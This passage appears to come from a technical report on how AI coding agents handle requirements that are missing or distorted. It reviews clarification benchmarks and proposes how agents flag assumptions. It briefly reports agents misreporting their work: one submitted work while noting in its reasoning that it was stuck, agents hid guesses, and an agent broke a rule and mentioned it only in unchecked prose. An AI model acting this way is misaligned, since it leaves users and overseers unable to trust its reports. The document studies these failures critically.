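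When developers add work that isn't based on a requirement, it may be unwanted, or it may meet a need that nobody wrote down. The student architect proposed a lightweight program for support staff to access the licence server, but he could justify it only with assumptions. When he discussed it with the manager, they identified a requirement for an interface that customers could adapt, and this replaced the assumptions in the proposal. Because the architect had labelled them as assumptions, the manager knew what he was being asked to confirm.

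Detailed links between requirements and design decisions take effort to create and maintain. Fricker and Glinz say that linking them one to one often takes too much effort, so implementation proposals link them in groups. In the ten industrial projects, a proposal covered eight requirements on average and as many as 51. A link this broad shows that the team considered a requirement, but not that the design meets it.

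A precise link between a requirement and code can also hide an error. Suppose a requirement calls for a staff member's approval, but a developer builds an automatic plausibility check instead and links it to that requirement. No student in the test-writing experiment noticed this substitution. A count of links would show the requirement as covered, and a reviewer would find the mistake only by reading the requirement and the code together.

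Side constraints often can't be linked to a piece of work. A developer obeys "do not change the ledger module" by leaving the module alone, so the constraint has to be linked to evidence that it was followed, such as a comparison of the module before and after the work.

Even thorough links can't reveal what the source omits. If the architect had linked all 51 of the manager's original requirements to the design, the 35 that emerged in the discussion would still have been missing.

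### Matching the check to the loss

| | Proposal | Read-back | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation loss | Can expose it, if the reviewer sees an unwanted consequence | Seldom exposes it | Can't expose it |
| Transmission loss | Exposes it if the reviewer knows the source | Exposes it if the person confirming knows the source | Exposes it |
| Interpretation error | Exposes it if it affects the design described | Exposes it if the receiver's wording shows the misreading | Exposes it if someone compares the work with the requirement |

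Suppose a human developer receives the user's sentence about refunds from the first section. If the developer repeats it word for word, the user will agree, and the four omitted requirements will still be missing. Restating it as "a manager approves anything over £1,000" is more useful because the user may then remember that the limit is £500.

A proposal gives the user more to react to. If the developer proposes returning every refund to the customer's card, the user may remember that customers get store credit after 90 days. The developer must also describe what happens to a £600 refund while it waits for a manager, which the written requirements don't cover. The user may not know the answer, so someone in finance may have to supply it.

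By tracing the sentence to the original document, the developer would find all four omissions and the £500 limit without taking up anyone else's time. It makes sense to do this before asking someone to review a proposal, so that the reviewer can concentrate on questions the document doesn't answer.

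## When agents ask questions, and how much asking recovers

An agent that can't open the source can still ask someone who knows what it contains. Several benchmarks measure how much missing information agents recover by asking. Nearly all use a language model to play the user, since it can answer thousands of questions under the same conditions.

### Questions before any code is written

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. The agent starts with an incomplete request and a workspace with some of the files. It questions a simulated client, who has the complete requirements, until it decides it knows enough.

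The researchers then start two separate runs, each with everything the agent has learned. In one, the agent builds the software without further contact, and it succeeds only if the program passes every acceptance test. In the other, it answers roughly five questions about what the client wants, and a model grades the answers. Because the runs are separate, the questions can't give the builder any hints.

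Two of the nine models also attempted the tasks with no contact at all and with the complete requirements from the start.

| Model | Measure | No contact | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Software passes every test | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Score for understanding | 41% | 72% | 93% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Software passes every test | 5% | 39% | 71% |
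| GLM-5.3 Flash | Score for understanding | 35% | 73% | 96% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the lost success for Luna and 52% for Flash. Some of that gain probably came from learning technical details. The tests run each program through an agreed interface with fixed inputs and outputs, and an agent that couldn't ask often had no way to learn what that interface was.

Luna and Flash were the cheapest models in the study. After asking questions, GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding on 67 of the 100 tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Li and colleagues didn't give the stronger models the complete requirements, so we can't tell how many of Astra's 33 failures came from missing information.

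### Questions the agents didn't ask

Agents could ask unlimited questions, but they stopped early. On average, they obtained the full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. These figures understate how much of the missing information the agents had, because they exclude partial answers and anything the agents inferred from the files.

Of the requirements that the client had fully explained, the agents later described 2.8% to 6.4% wrongly and another 2.4% to 14.9% incompletely. These interpretation errors were much less common than requirements the agents never fully learned.

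Agents also understood some requirements but built them wrongly, which happened with 6% to 8% of all requirements. In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if a customer's past data were malformed, but return an empty result if there were no past data. However, its program first converted the input to a list, which turned one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list, so no error appeared. A read-back would not have caught this, because Luna had understood the rule correctly.

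### Requirements that arrive during the work

Many users explain what they want in stages. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) adapts 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks to test how agents handle this. The original tasks give the agent complete instructions. In the adapted versions, a simulated user starts with a brief description, inspects the agent's plan and code, and reveals further requirements as the work goes on. The researchers modelled this user on the "expert nitpickers" in *SWE-chat*.

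| Model | Complete instructions | Requirements in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 19% |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks as before and took more than three times as many steps. Each figure for complete instructions comes from a single run, so Sonnet's small drop means little.

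The strongest models learned most of what the user wanted. By the end, code from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed more than 90% of each task's goals on average, according to a model that scored it. But missing a single goal can be enough to fail a task. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful runs, allowing multiple labels per run. Forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each made up about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings made up about 14%. About 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a fault in the test.

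Another comparison used a plainer simulated user, which tended to give all the requirements at once. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29% of the tasks with this user, still far below their scores with the original instructions. One possible reason, which the experiment wasn't designed to test, is that the simulated user lost details when it restated the instructions, as any summariser might.

### When an answer is still useful

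*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures the effect of timing separately from the agent's skill at asking. In 84 tasks with missing information, the researchers supplied it themselves after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on two of the three benchmarks, for two kinds of missing information: the goal (what to produce) and the input (which data to use).

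| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Coding, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Coding, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

The paper concludes that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. The conclusion about the goal fits the tool-use tasks well. They take only 6 to 20 steps, so an agent that starts in the wrong direction soon uses up most of its budget. That conclusion doesn't fit the coding tasks, where learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success by 25 points.

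The evidence on inputs is weaker. In the tool-use tasks, an answer given 30% or 50% of the way through a task improved success by only 3 points. Each row is based on 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences may be noise. On the third benchmark, which simulates office work, the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference, perhaps because agents succeeded on only 20% of those tasks even when they knew the goal from the start.

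When models could choose whether and when to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of them, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better.

Li and colleagues also tested timing by letting agents keep questioning the client while writing code. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's from 39% to 13%. This is surprising because an agent allowed to ask at any time could still ask everything first. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's newer answers. The forgotten requirements in *SWE-INTERACT* point to a similar weakness.

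An agent can't always ask everything at the start, though. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later.

### Knowing when to ask

Some gaps become visible only after the agent has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) presents 300 tasks built around such gaps, half in coding and half in writing database queries. Each task contains three to five *blockers*, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information. For example, one query has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

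The agent can ask a simulated human questions. If a question concerns one of the blockers, the simulated human supplies the missing fact. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Solved, full information | Solved, had to ask | Blockers resolved | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
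| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 46% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69% | 9% | 35% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 85% | 5% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67% | 1% | 27% | 48% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67% | 2% | 24% | 44% |

Between 44% and 74% of the questions were needless, yet on the coding tasks every model left most of the blockers unresolved. A question counted as needless if it matched none of the planted blockers, so the figure may include some sensible questions about other things. The drop in success is larger than we should expect in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, and one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task.

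The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45% of one category of its failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

Training can improve this judgement. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for each question that addressed a blocker and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped it with coding, and vice versa.

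Another approach uses a separate agent to notice gaps, as in *Ask or Assume*. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its pair of agents resolved 69.4% of issues that had details missing, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that both looked for gaps and wrote the code. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports rates of 54.8% with no questions and 70.4% with the full description. By these figures, the pair recovered 94% of the loss caused by the missing details, and the single agent recovered 41%.

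According to the same post, the pair asked questions on 69% of tasks, about three each time. On the other tasks it did about as well as an agent that couldn't ask, so it seems to have recognised when it didn't need to. A version built on Kimi K2.6 asked on 87% of tasks and averaged almost nine questions, but it resolved the same share, 69.4%. The post doesn't report how many questions were needless, but the extra ones don't seem to have helped much.

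These results may not carry over to other work. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, which Trinh and colleagues avoided because leading models have memorised many of its problems. *CONTRA* (2026) tested the *Ask or Assume* method on different programming problems and found that it often failed to ask necessary questions. *CONTRA*'s own method, which looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, gave the best balance between missed and needless questions with all four models tested.

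A useful question helps only if the agent uses the answer well. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had six models question simulated users about 341 pieces of software and then write a requirements document for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of questions that clarified at least one requirement, at 33%, but its documents were among the least accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the most accurate documents, though only 20% of its questions clarified a requirement. Sol may have filled many gaps with good guesses. The accuracy score doesn't penalise extra requirements unless they conflict with real ones, so it doesn't measure how many of Sol's guesses were unsupported additions.

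### Showing the user an example

An agent can show the user a test or a sample result and ask whether it is right, instead of asking an open question. Trinh and colleagues cite 2022 work by Lahiri and colleagues that uses tests this way to determine what a user wants. None of the benchmarks in this section compares this method with ordinary questions, so the case for it here is indirect.

It is based mostly on the kinds of mistakes agents make. In one *SWE-Clar* task, Luna described how a filter should work but did not say what should happen when nothing matched. A sample search with no matches would have exposed the omission. In the *AppSci-Bench* run described in the first section, one of the agent's five test scenarios rewarded it for asking bank customers for an account identifier. Someone at the bank who read that scenario might have objected at once.

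In the refund example, the agent could show the user a sample log entry, such as "3 March, £40 refunded to card." The user might then notice that the entry gives no reason for the refund. This works like the proposals at ABB, on a much smaller scale.

Examples cover only the cases the agent thinks of, and no sample refund would reveal that the ledger module is off limits. Users may also approve a wrong example without reading it closely, as air traffic controllers sometimes accept a wrong read-back.

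### Users who hold the whole specification

The main weakness of these experiments is that the simulated users know the answers. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), *SWE-Clar*, *SWE-INTERACT* and *HiL-Bench*, the model that plays the user has the complete requirements or the missing facts. A real user may have read the document months ago or only heard about it.

Suppose the agent asks the user in the refund example how large a "big" refund is and whether any part of the code is off limits. The user might answer, "A few hundred pounds, I think, and nothing that I know of." This adds almost nothing to the original sentence, though the agent could mistake it for confirmation. The agent can't find the £500 limit, the ledger ban or the 90-day rule in the code. If the user has a 70% chance of remembering each one, independently of the others, the agent will learn all three only 34% of the time, even if it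 asks the right questions.

Chen and colleagues come closest to testing this, because their simulated users behaved differently from one another. When the user answered precisely, 45% of the models' questions clarified at least one requirement, compared with 21% when the user kept changing their mind and 18% when the user answered vaguely. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after two or three rounds with the precise user but continued for 14 or 15 with the vague one. The benchmark doesn't penalize models for those extra rounds, whereas the comparison in the section on theory counted asking as taking 15 minutes of someone's attention. Even the vague user had the full document, so a user who had forgotten it would probably help even less.

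Simulated users also make mistakes. In *SWE-Clar*, a second model checked the client's replies before the agent saw them. It sent back 561 of 4,418 for revision, and just over half of those had been wrong. So at least 7% of the client's first drafts contained an error, although the client had all the requirements and did not have to remember anything. Real users seldom have anyone to check their answers. Raghavendra and colleagues cite several studies that found simulated users too cooperative, which can make agents look more successful than they would be with people.

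In other ways, real users can do more than simulated ones. A simulated client can't reveal a requirement that isn't in its document, whereas the product manager in the previous section thought of 35 new requirements when he saw a proposal. A real user can also ask a colleague or send the agent the document itself.

*SWE-Clar* deliberately prevents the agent from getting the whole specification by asking for it. If the agent tries, the client is instructed to ask which part it wants to discuss. This is reasonable in a test of questioning skill, but asking where the requirements are written down may be the best question for a user with a poor memory, and the test excludes it. Luna's pass rate was 75% when it had the complete requirements and 49% when it had the client's answers instead.

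## How an agent should flag the difference

When an agent asks where to find the written requirements, the user may send the document, name a colleague or not know. The agent then has to decide what to build and what to tell the user about any gaps. It can do this in five steps:

1. Record whether each requirement came from the source, the summary or the agent's own inference.
2. Open the source, if the agent can reach it.
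3. Compare the summary with the source clause by clause.
4. Sort the differences by type of error.
5. For each difference, proceed, proceed and state the assumption, ask, or stop.

Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, but none of the studies described so far tested the whole procedure.

### Finding the differences

The first step matters because an inference soon looks like a fact, as £1,000 would once the agent in the refund example had written it into the code. A record of origins doesn't prevent wrong guesses, but it shows which items to check first. Before the agent has opened any document, its record might look like this:

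| Requirement as the agent understands it | Origin |
|---|---|
| Allow full and partial refunds | Summary |
| Keep a log | Summary |
| A manager approves big refunds | Summary, which has "should probably" |
| "Big" means over £1,000 | Inference, with no evidence |
| A repeated request pays only once | Inference from how the code handles charges |
| Money goes back to the customer's card | Inference, with no evidence |

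*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for opening the source. It studies a benchmark of 1,899 tasks in which a model receives a long document and a short request. In one task, the request is to log anomalies in a stream of events, but the document also requires a particular warning label whenever an event number is missing. A model that finds the gap but omits the label fails. Only 23% of such rules could be inferred from the request, while 95.5% could be traced to the document. The benchmark's designers chose tasks that depend on the document, so a larger share of the rules can probably be inferred from ordinary requests.

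Even with the source in view, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by missing a single requirement, and three quarters of those missed requirements were local rules. Yet when Zhong and colleagues told the model to list the rules, its lists covered 94.4% of the rules that mattered.

Next, the model wrote the list of rules before answering, then checked its draft against each entry and repaired any violations. This raised the share of tasks completed to 28.1%. General criticism of the draft, with the same amount of computation, brought no improvement, and shuffled lists made the results worse, so the modest gain came from having the right rules. GPT-5.1 is now an old model, but its results show that an agent can write down nearly every rule and still break one.

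The agent should look for anything in the source that the summary omits and anything in the summary that the source doesn't contain. It should compare numbers, names and words such as "must", not just topics. The type of difference then suggests what to do first.

| Difference | Refund example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The ban on changing the ledger module is missing | Follow the source |
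| Weakening | "Must" has become "should probably" | Use the source's wording |
| Substitution | £1,000 has replaced £500 | Drop the figure if the agent chose it. If the user did, find out why |
| Unsupported addition | The code silently drops duplicate requests | Remove it or offer it as a suggestion |
| Outdated source | The user remembers a draft with a £200 limit | Find the current version |

The comparison can't reveal what both texts omit, such as where to hold a £600 refund awaiting approval.

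### When to proceed, ask or stop

The last step depends on whether the agent can find the missing fact and whether someone can undo the action if the agent is wrong.

| | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found the fact in the source or the project | Proceed | Proceed, unless the user's words conflict with it |
| Someone else can supply the fact | Proceed and state the assumption | Ask first |
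| Nobody within reach knows | Proceed and state the assumption | Stop |

"Ask" and "stop" apply only to the action in question. An agent waiting to hear about the approval limit can still write the log.

An agent can often make an action reversible. For example, it can build a refund feature but leave it switched off, because paying a customer can't be undone. OpenAI (2025) gives a similar example in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. When a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, the recommended reply offers to archive them instead, so the user can get them back.

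An agent should ask about the overall goal early, even when it could undo every step. If it spends three days building refunds for the wrong payment system, someone can delete the code but can't recover the time.

### What to put in the flag

A *flag* is a message that tells the principal about a difference the agent could not resolve. It should contain five things:

- what the agent relied on
- what it did not see
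- what it assumed
- what would change if an assumption is wrong
- the one decision it needs

Suppose the agent in the refund example finds a comment in the payments code that refers to a refund policy on the finance team's drive, which the agent can't open. A good flag would be:

> I've built full and partial refunds, with a log, and left the feature switched off. I worked from your message and the existing payments code, which refers to a refund policy on the finance drive that I can't open. I don't know what counts as a big refund, so for now a manager has to approve every refund. If the policy sets a limit, I only need to change one setting. I've also assumed that money always goes back to the customer's card. If that's wrong for some purchases, I'll have to rework the payment step before launch. Can you send me the policy, or tell me who in finance can?

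A bad flag would be:

> The refund feature is done and all tests pass! I made a few reasonable assumptions about approvals and edge cases, in line with best practice. You may want to check the feature against company policies before you go live.

Everything in the second message could be true, but it names no assumptions, so the user can't spot a wrong one. It also leaves the user to look for a policy without mentioning that the agent knows where it is. The passing tests are weak evidence because the agent wrote them from the same sentence as the code.

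In the good flag, the agent asks for the policy instead of the approval limit. The limit would settle only one of its assumptions, while the policy would settle both and reveal the ban on changing the ledger module, which the agent had no reason to ask about. Requiring approval for every refund is safe whatever the limit is, though it takes up managers' time.

The evidence for this format is indirect. The implementation proposals at ABB contained similar information and helped product managers find misreadings. The agents given ambiguous data columns almost never told the user that they had guessed. The limit of one decision is a judgement, based on the fact that people's attention lapses when they check a long series of mostly correct items. An agent with several questions should ask the one where a wrong guess would do the most harm, and list its other guesses as assumptions. It can't treat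 approval for a second irreversible action as an assumption, and has to wait for a separate answer before taking that action.

An agent should also label every assumption. In another example from OpenAI, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. The recommended reply gives the user a plan to confirm. It labels non-stop flights as an assumption but lists a $4,000 budget as if the user had set it. The request contains no budget, and a user who skims the plan could approve that figure without realising where it came from.

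### Passing a binding rule to another agent

If the agent delegates part of the work, the sub-agent won't see the flag. The agent should give it each binding rule word for word, together with the action that the rule forbids and the person who can lift it. For two of the refund rules, the note could look like this:

| | Approval | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "A manager must approve refunds over £500" | "Do not change the ledger module" |
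| Source | Refund policy, requirement 4 | Refund policy, requirement 5 |
| Stop | Don't pay a refund over £500 until a manager has approved it | Don't edit any file in the module |
| Who can lift it | A manager, for one refund at a time | Not in the policy: ask the user |
| Until then | Hold the refund. The policy doesn't cover where | Put new code in a separate module |

The order to stop has its own row because restoring it made the most difference in the experiments with damaged handoff notes. The row on who can lift the rule should also state how far that person's authority extends, since a manager who can approve a £600 refund may not be able to abolish the limit. If the policy doesn't name anyone, the agent should show that the name is missing instead of filling in a plausible one.

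*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a tool that handles exceptions similarly. An agent that can't meet a rule may request a *waiver*, which is temporary permission to depart from the rule. Only a human can grant the waiver, with a named owner and an expiry date. An expired waiver blocks the work until someone renews it or resolves the problem. Grabowski added formal requests because an agent in an early run had broken a rule and described this only in prose that no automatic check read.

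A flag can fail in the same way if the agent writes it and carries on. When a rule is binding, the agent should therefore report the problem and hold off on the forbidden action. A waiver also records that someone has lifted a rule, which a list of constraints can't do if the program only adds to it. Grabowski tested the tool on small tasks and doesn't report how many errors the waivers prevented.

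Agents should be just as careful with approvals that reach them second-hand. If a handoff note includes "the manager has approved this", the receiving agent has only a report of an approval and should look for the approval itself before paying. Summarisers can change "the manager is looking at it" to "approved", just as they can change "must" to "should probably".

### When the summary and the source conflict

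The user's sentence may also contradict the policy, rather than being vaguer than it. For example, the user might write, "Managers sign off anything over £1,000", when the policy sets the limit at £500. The user may have misremembered, or finance may have raised the limit yesterday.

The wording helps distinguish the two. People who summarise often drop rules and blur numbers, but they less often produce a precise new number by accident. Suppose that one limit in ten has changed since someone wrote the policy down. If the limit has changed, the user gives the new figure nine times out of ten. If it hasn't, the user gives a wrong figure one time in twenty. The chance that the limit has really changed is then

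(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

A user might well choose the word "big" whether or not the limit had changed, so it leaves the chance of a change at about 10%. An explicit reference to the old rule, such as "£1,000 now, not £500", leaves little doubt that the change is deliberate. Dates help too, since a message can't reflect a policy revision that came after it.

A user may intend a change without having the authority to make it. Finance, customer support and engineering agreed the policy, so a junior developer probably can't raise the limit alone. If the agent asks only "Did you mean £1,000?", a yes confirms the user's intent but not their authority. Asking "Has finance changed the limit from £500?" checks both.

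While it waits, the agent can use £500. Every refund over £1,000 is also over £500, so this satisfies both versions, though it requires some extra approvals. But the stricter rule can sometimes do harm. For example, the user might write that customers now have 120 days to get their money back when the policy says 90. If the user is right, using 90 days will deny some customers money they are owed. If the user is wrong, using 120 days will make the shop pay out money that it can't easily recover. In that case, the agent should ask before anyone switches the feature on.

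If the summary leaves out a detail, the agent should follow the source, because people often drop details from summaries without meaning to cancel them. If the summary contradicts the source in specific terms, the agent should treat this as evidence of a change and ask someone with the authority to confirm it. After that person confirms the change, somebody should update the source. Otherwise the next agent will face the same conflict, as the testers at the embedded-systems company did when developers changed requirements without telling anyone.

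### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. The model may raise things the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made.

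This supports telling the user about an inference instead of acting on it silently. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version of the Model Spec also has a subsection on context, which explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions. According to Mowshowitz, context should not override the details of a request. So an agent that remembers an old chat about a £500 limit shouldn't quietly substitute that figure for the £1,000 in today's message.

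The 2025 version covers instructions that reach a model indirectly. Files, web pages and tool results have no authority by default, but a user can give them some. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to build a feature normally expects it to follow the project's instruction files. If the agent isn't sure the user would want it to follow such an instruction, it should ask if the side effects could be serious. If they couldn't, it should make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty" in its final answer. Sub-agents must work within the same limits as the agent that delegates to them and obey later changes, including orders to stop.

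By these rules, a refund policy that the agent finds is evidence of what the user wants, but it doesn't outrank the user's message. However, OpenAI also told models to check before any costly action if the user may have misremembered something, so the agent should still ask about a conflict over the approval limit. Mowshowitz considers the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version, which also tells models not to delegate a forbidden action to get around a restriction.

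Users can now explicitly override the rule that models should control side effects, such as deleting files or spending money. Previously, nobody could. Mowshowitz regrets the change but mentions an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference. The change gives an agent working from a summary another reason to record where instructions came from. "Delete them without checking with me" counts as an override if the user wrote it, but a summariser may have added it.

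Under Anthropic's constitution, a model should also infer some preferences that users never state, and an orchestrating model has the role of a user or operator towards its sub-agents. That role doesn't show that a human approved what the orchestrator passes on. Askell and colleagues describe the constitution as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and they aim to make all other guidance consistent with it.

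Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how models should behave, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those models are now old, but a team still shouldn't rely on an agent to flag its assumptions just because its developer has told it to.

### Three policies

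An agent also needs a default for the many small gaps that don't justify a full investigation. It could follow the user's words, infer what the user wants and disclose the inference, or always ask.

The case for following the user's words is that the user knows things the agent doesn't, including recent changes of plan. Following them also makes the agent's behaviour predictable, and users who watch its work closely can correct it. This policy gives the agent the least room to put its own preferences in place of the user's.

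A user's words often don't determine what the agent should do. For example, an agent can't follow "big" literally, so it has to choose a figure. Literal obedience also does badly when the user is missing facts, as the *TiGanEval* results showed. For example, the checkout that charges customers twice matches the user's request exactly.

An agent that infers what the user wants and says so can use everything in the project and keep working while the user is busy. If it reports the inference clearly, the user can correct it in one message. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

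The main objection to this policy is overreach. An agent that looks for the intention behind every sentence can find one that suits the design it already prefers. Disclosure doesn't repair an irreversible mistake, and the work may go to waste if the user reads the disclosure only at the end. A list of 40 assumptions technically discloses everything, but few users will finish it.

If the agent always asks, the decisions stay with the person who has to live with them. Of the three policies, only asking can reveal a want nobody has written down. But it assumes the user knows the answer. It also takes up the user's time, and teams that use AI heavily may have little to spare. Díaz and colleagues cite a report by the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, in which adopting AI was associated with 98% more merged code changes and 91% more time spent reviewing them. Too many questions also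 make the answers less reliable. OpenAI warned that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

The best default is for the agent to infer what the user wants and disclose that it has done so. But it should ask before any irreversible action that depends on a guess, and it should not let an inference override something the user has stated specifically. These two limits cover most of the cases behind the objection about overreach. The agent can follow this policy only if it notices when it has made an inference, and many agents in the experiments did not, so it needs the record of origins even for small tasks.

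### Giving the agent a maintained specification

A team can avoid some of these conflicts with spec-driven development, in which people and agents work from one version-controlled specification. Agents then know where to find the source, every sub-agent can read the same text, and any change of mind is recorded with a date. Díaz and colleagues point out that when a team works only through chat, nobody can later explain why a piece of code exists without reconstructing a conversation that the team has rarely kept. Their case for spec-driven development rests mostly on practitioners' reports, because they know of no peer-reviewed study that has measured its effects.

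In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) argues that the specification is the lasting product and the code is replaceable. He gave Claude Code a 926-word specification for a coding agent, and it wrote a working program. That program implemented the same specification again, and he checked both versions by hand. He concludes that reviewers should focus on the specification, because any error there spreads to every program built from it.

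A language model wrote those 926 words from a prompt. The experiment shows that they were enough to build a program that matches them, but it doesn't test whether they captured what somebody wanted. That hardly matters for a demonstration, where any reasonable coding agent would do, but it matters a great deal for refunds. Suppose an agent expands the user's sentence about "big" refunds into a specification that includes "Refunds over £1,000 require a manager's approval". The code, tests and documentation will all agree with the specification, and later agents will treat it as the source. They might have asked what the user meant by "big", but they won't ask about £1,000.

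Monperrus suggests giving a specification to two engineers or two models and comparing what they build. The comparison may well expose an ambiguous word such as "big", because the two could choose different limits, but it won't catch a wrong limit of £1,000, because both will build it. It can also miss an unstated assumption they share, such as that refunds always go back to the card.

He also recommends treating any behaviour missing from the specification as intentionally undefined. This works only if the writer considered the case and chose to leave it open. Replacing the code carries a similar risk. In the invented shop, the existing code shows that a repeated request must not charge a customer twice. If the specification omits that rule, a team that regenerates the code from the specification may lose the only record of it.

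Grabowski's tool guards against some of these errors. It blocks code that relies on a component without declaring it, and it won't mark a component as verified unless it passes tests. The tool can't determine whether new wording makes a rule stricter or looser, so it treats any rewording of a rule that other components depend on as a breaking change. By default, a human has to accept the change. This could catch a later agent changing "must" to "should", but not a mistake in the first version, which has no earlier text to compare against. In the tool's unsupervised mode, agents write the specification and the code, and a reviewing model makes decisions that the human checks afterwards. The human still sets the goal, but if that goal is one sentence written from memory, the whole specification depends on that sentence.

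The team should keep the original document or conversation and link each clause of the specification to it, or mark the clause as an inference. Someone who knows what the principal wants should then review the specification. Monperrus suggests a limit of 1,500 words, or 15 minutes' reading, which makes such a review realistic. Larger systems need more, and he mentions one project whose specification runs to about 34,900 words. Until someone has done that review, an agent should record the clauses of an agent-written specification as coming from a summary, even if the document looks official.
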